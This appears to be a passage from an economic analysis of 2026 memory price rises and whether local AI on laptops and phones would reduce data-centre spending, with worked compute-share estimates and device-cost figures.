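Local AI needs a lot of memory, and data centres were driving up memory prices. Revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments rose about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, though some of the rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

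If the $800 upgrade in the earlier example had risen in price by the same factor, then a year earlier it would have cost about $180, or 16 cents per hour of use instead of 73.

Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise another 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% for flash storage. 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) reports that manufacturers were shifting production to server memory and that the supply for PCs could shrink in 2027. Phone makers were cutting production as memory costs rose. New laptops designed for local AI, with up to 128 GB of memory, cost as much as $6,000.

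TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If that is right, higher prices probably explain more of the 2026 spending increase than Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion in extra component costs suggests. Long-term contracts may explain part of the difference, since 蘇 reports that these contracts were holding down some server memory prices.

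Thompson expects the shortage to make local AI uneconomical for the foreseeable future, by which time people may have built their habits around data centres. TrendForce's forecasts support this for 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly price increases that add up to between 8% and 31% over the year. The argument is weaker after 2027, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and the PC's history suggests that people will buy their own machines once they are cheap enough.

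### What a shift would do to data-centre spending

Most questions could move to personal devices while most of the work stays in data centres. Suppose a data centre handles 800 easy questions that take one unit of compute each and 200 agent tasks that take 20 units each. These numbers are invented, but agent tasks do use far more compute than simple questions. If every easy question moved to a laptop, the data centre would lose 80% of its requests but only 17% of its work.

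The table shows how long the remaining work would have to grow to make up for that loss, and for a much larger one. The faster growth rate is the rate at which Google's token count grew over the year to September 2026.

| Share of compute that moves to devices | Growth needed to replace it | Time at 4.6-fold a year | Time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2-fold | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| 80% | 5-fold | 13 months | 6 years |

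A shift to personal devices would probably do little to reduce data-centre spending while demand is growing as fast as it did in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Other customers would therefore quickly take up any capacity freed by users moving to laptops. Once growth slowed, the shift could be very damaging, especially for companies that had borrowed to build data centres.

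Agents might eventually run on personal machines too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave the same open-weight model 80 multi-step computer tasks on an M4 Max and on a server with eight Nvidia chips. It completed 37.5% of them on the M4 Max and 39.7% on the server, but took about 11 times as long on the M4 Max. Someone waiting for the result would choose the server, but someone who leaves an agent working overnight may not mind the delay. The $2,400 machine from the earlier example costs $0.27 an hour if it works eight hours a night. The researchers warn that agents running all the time on people's own devices could raise total energy use, even if each query uses less.

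Spending on more capable devices would also replace some of the lost spending on data centres. If AI hardware added $50 to the price of each of the 1.2 billion phones sold a year and $300 to each of the 250 million PCs, buyers would spend an extra $135 billion a year. That is a little under a fifth of what the four largest data-centre builders planned to spend in 2026. Memory makers could profit from either kind of spending, but data-centre owners would have less use for their buildings.
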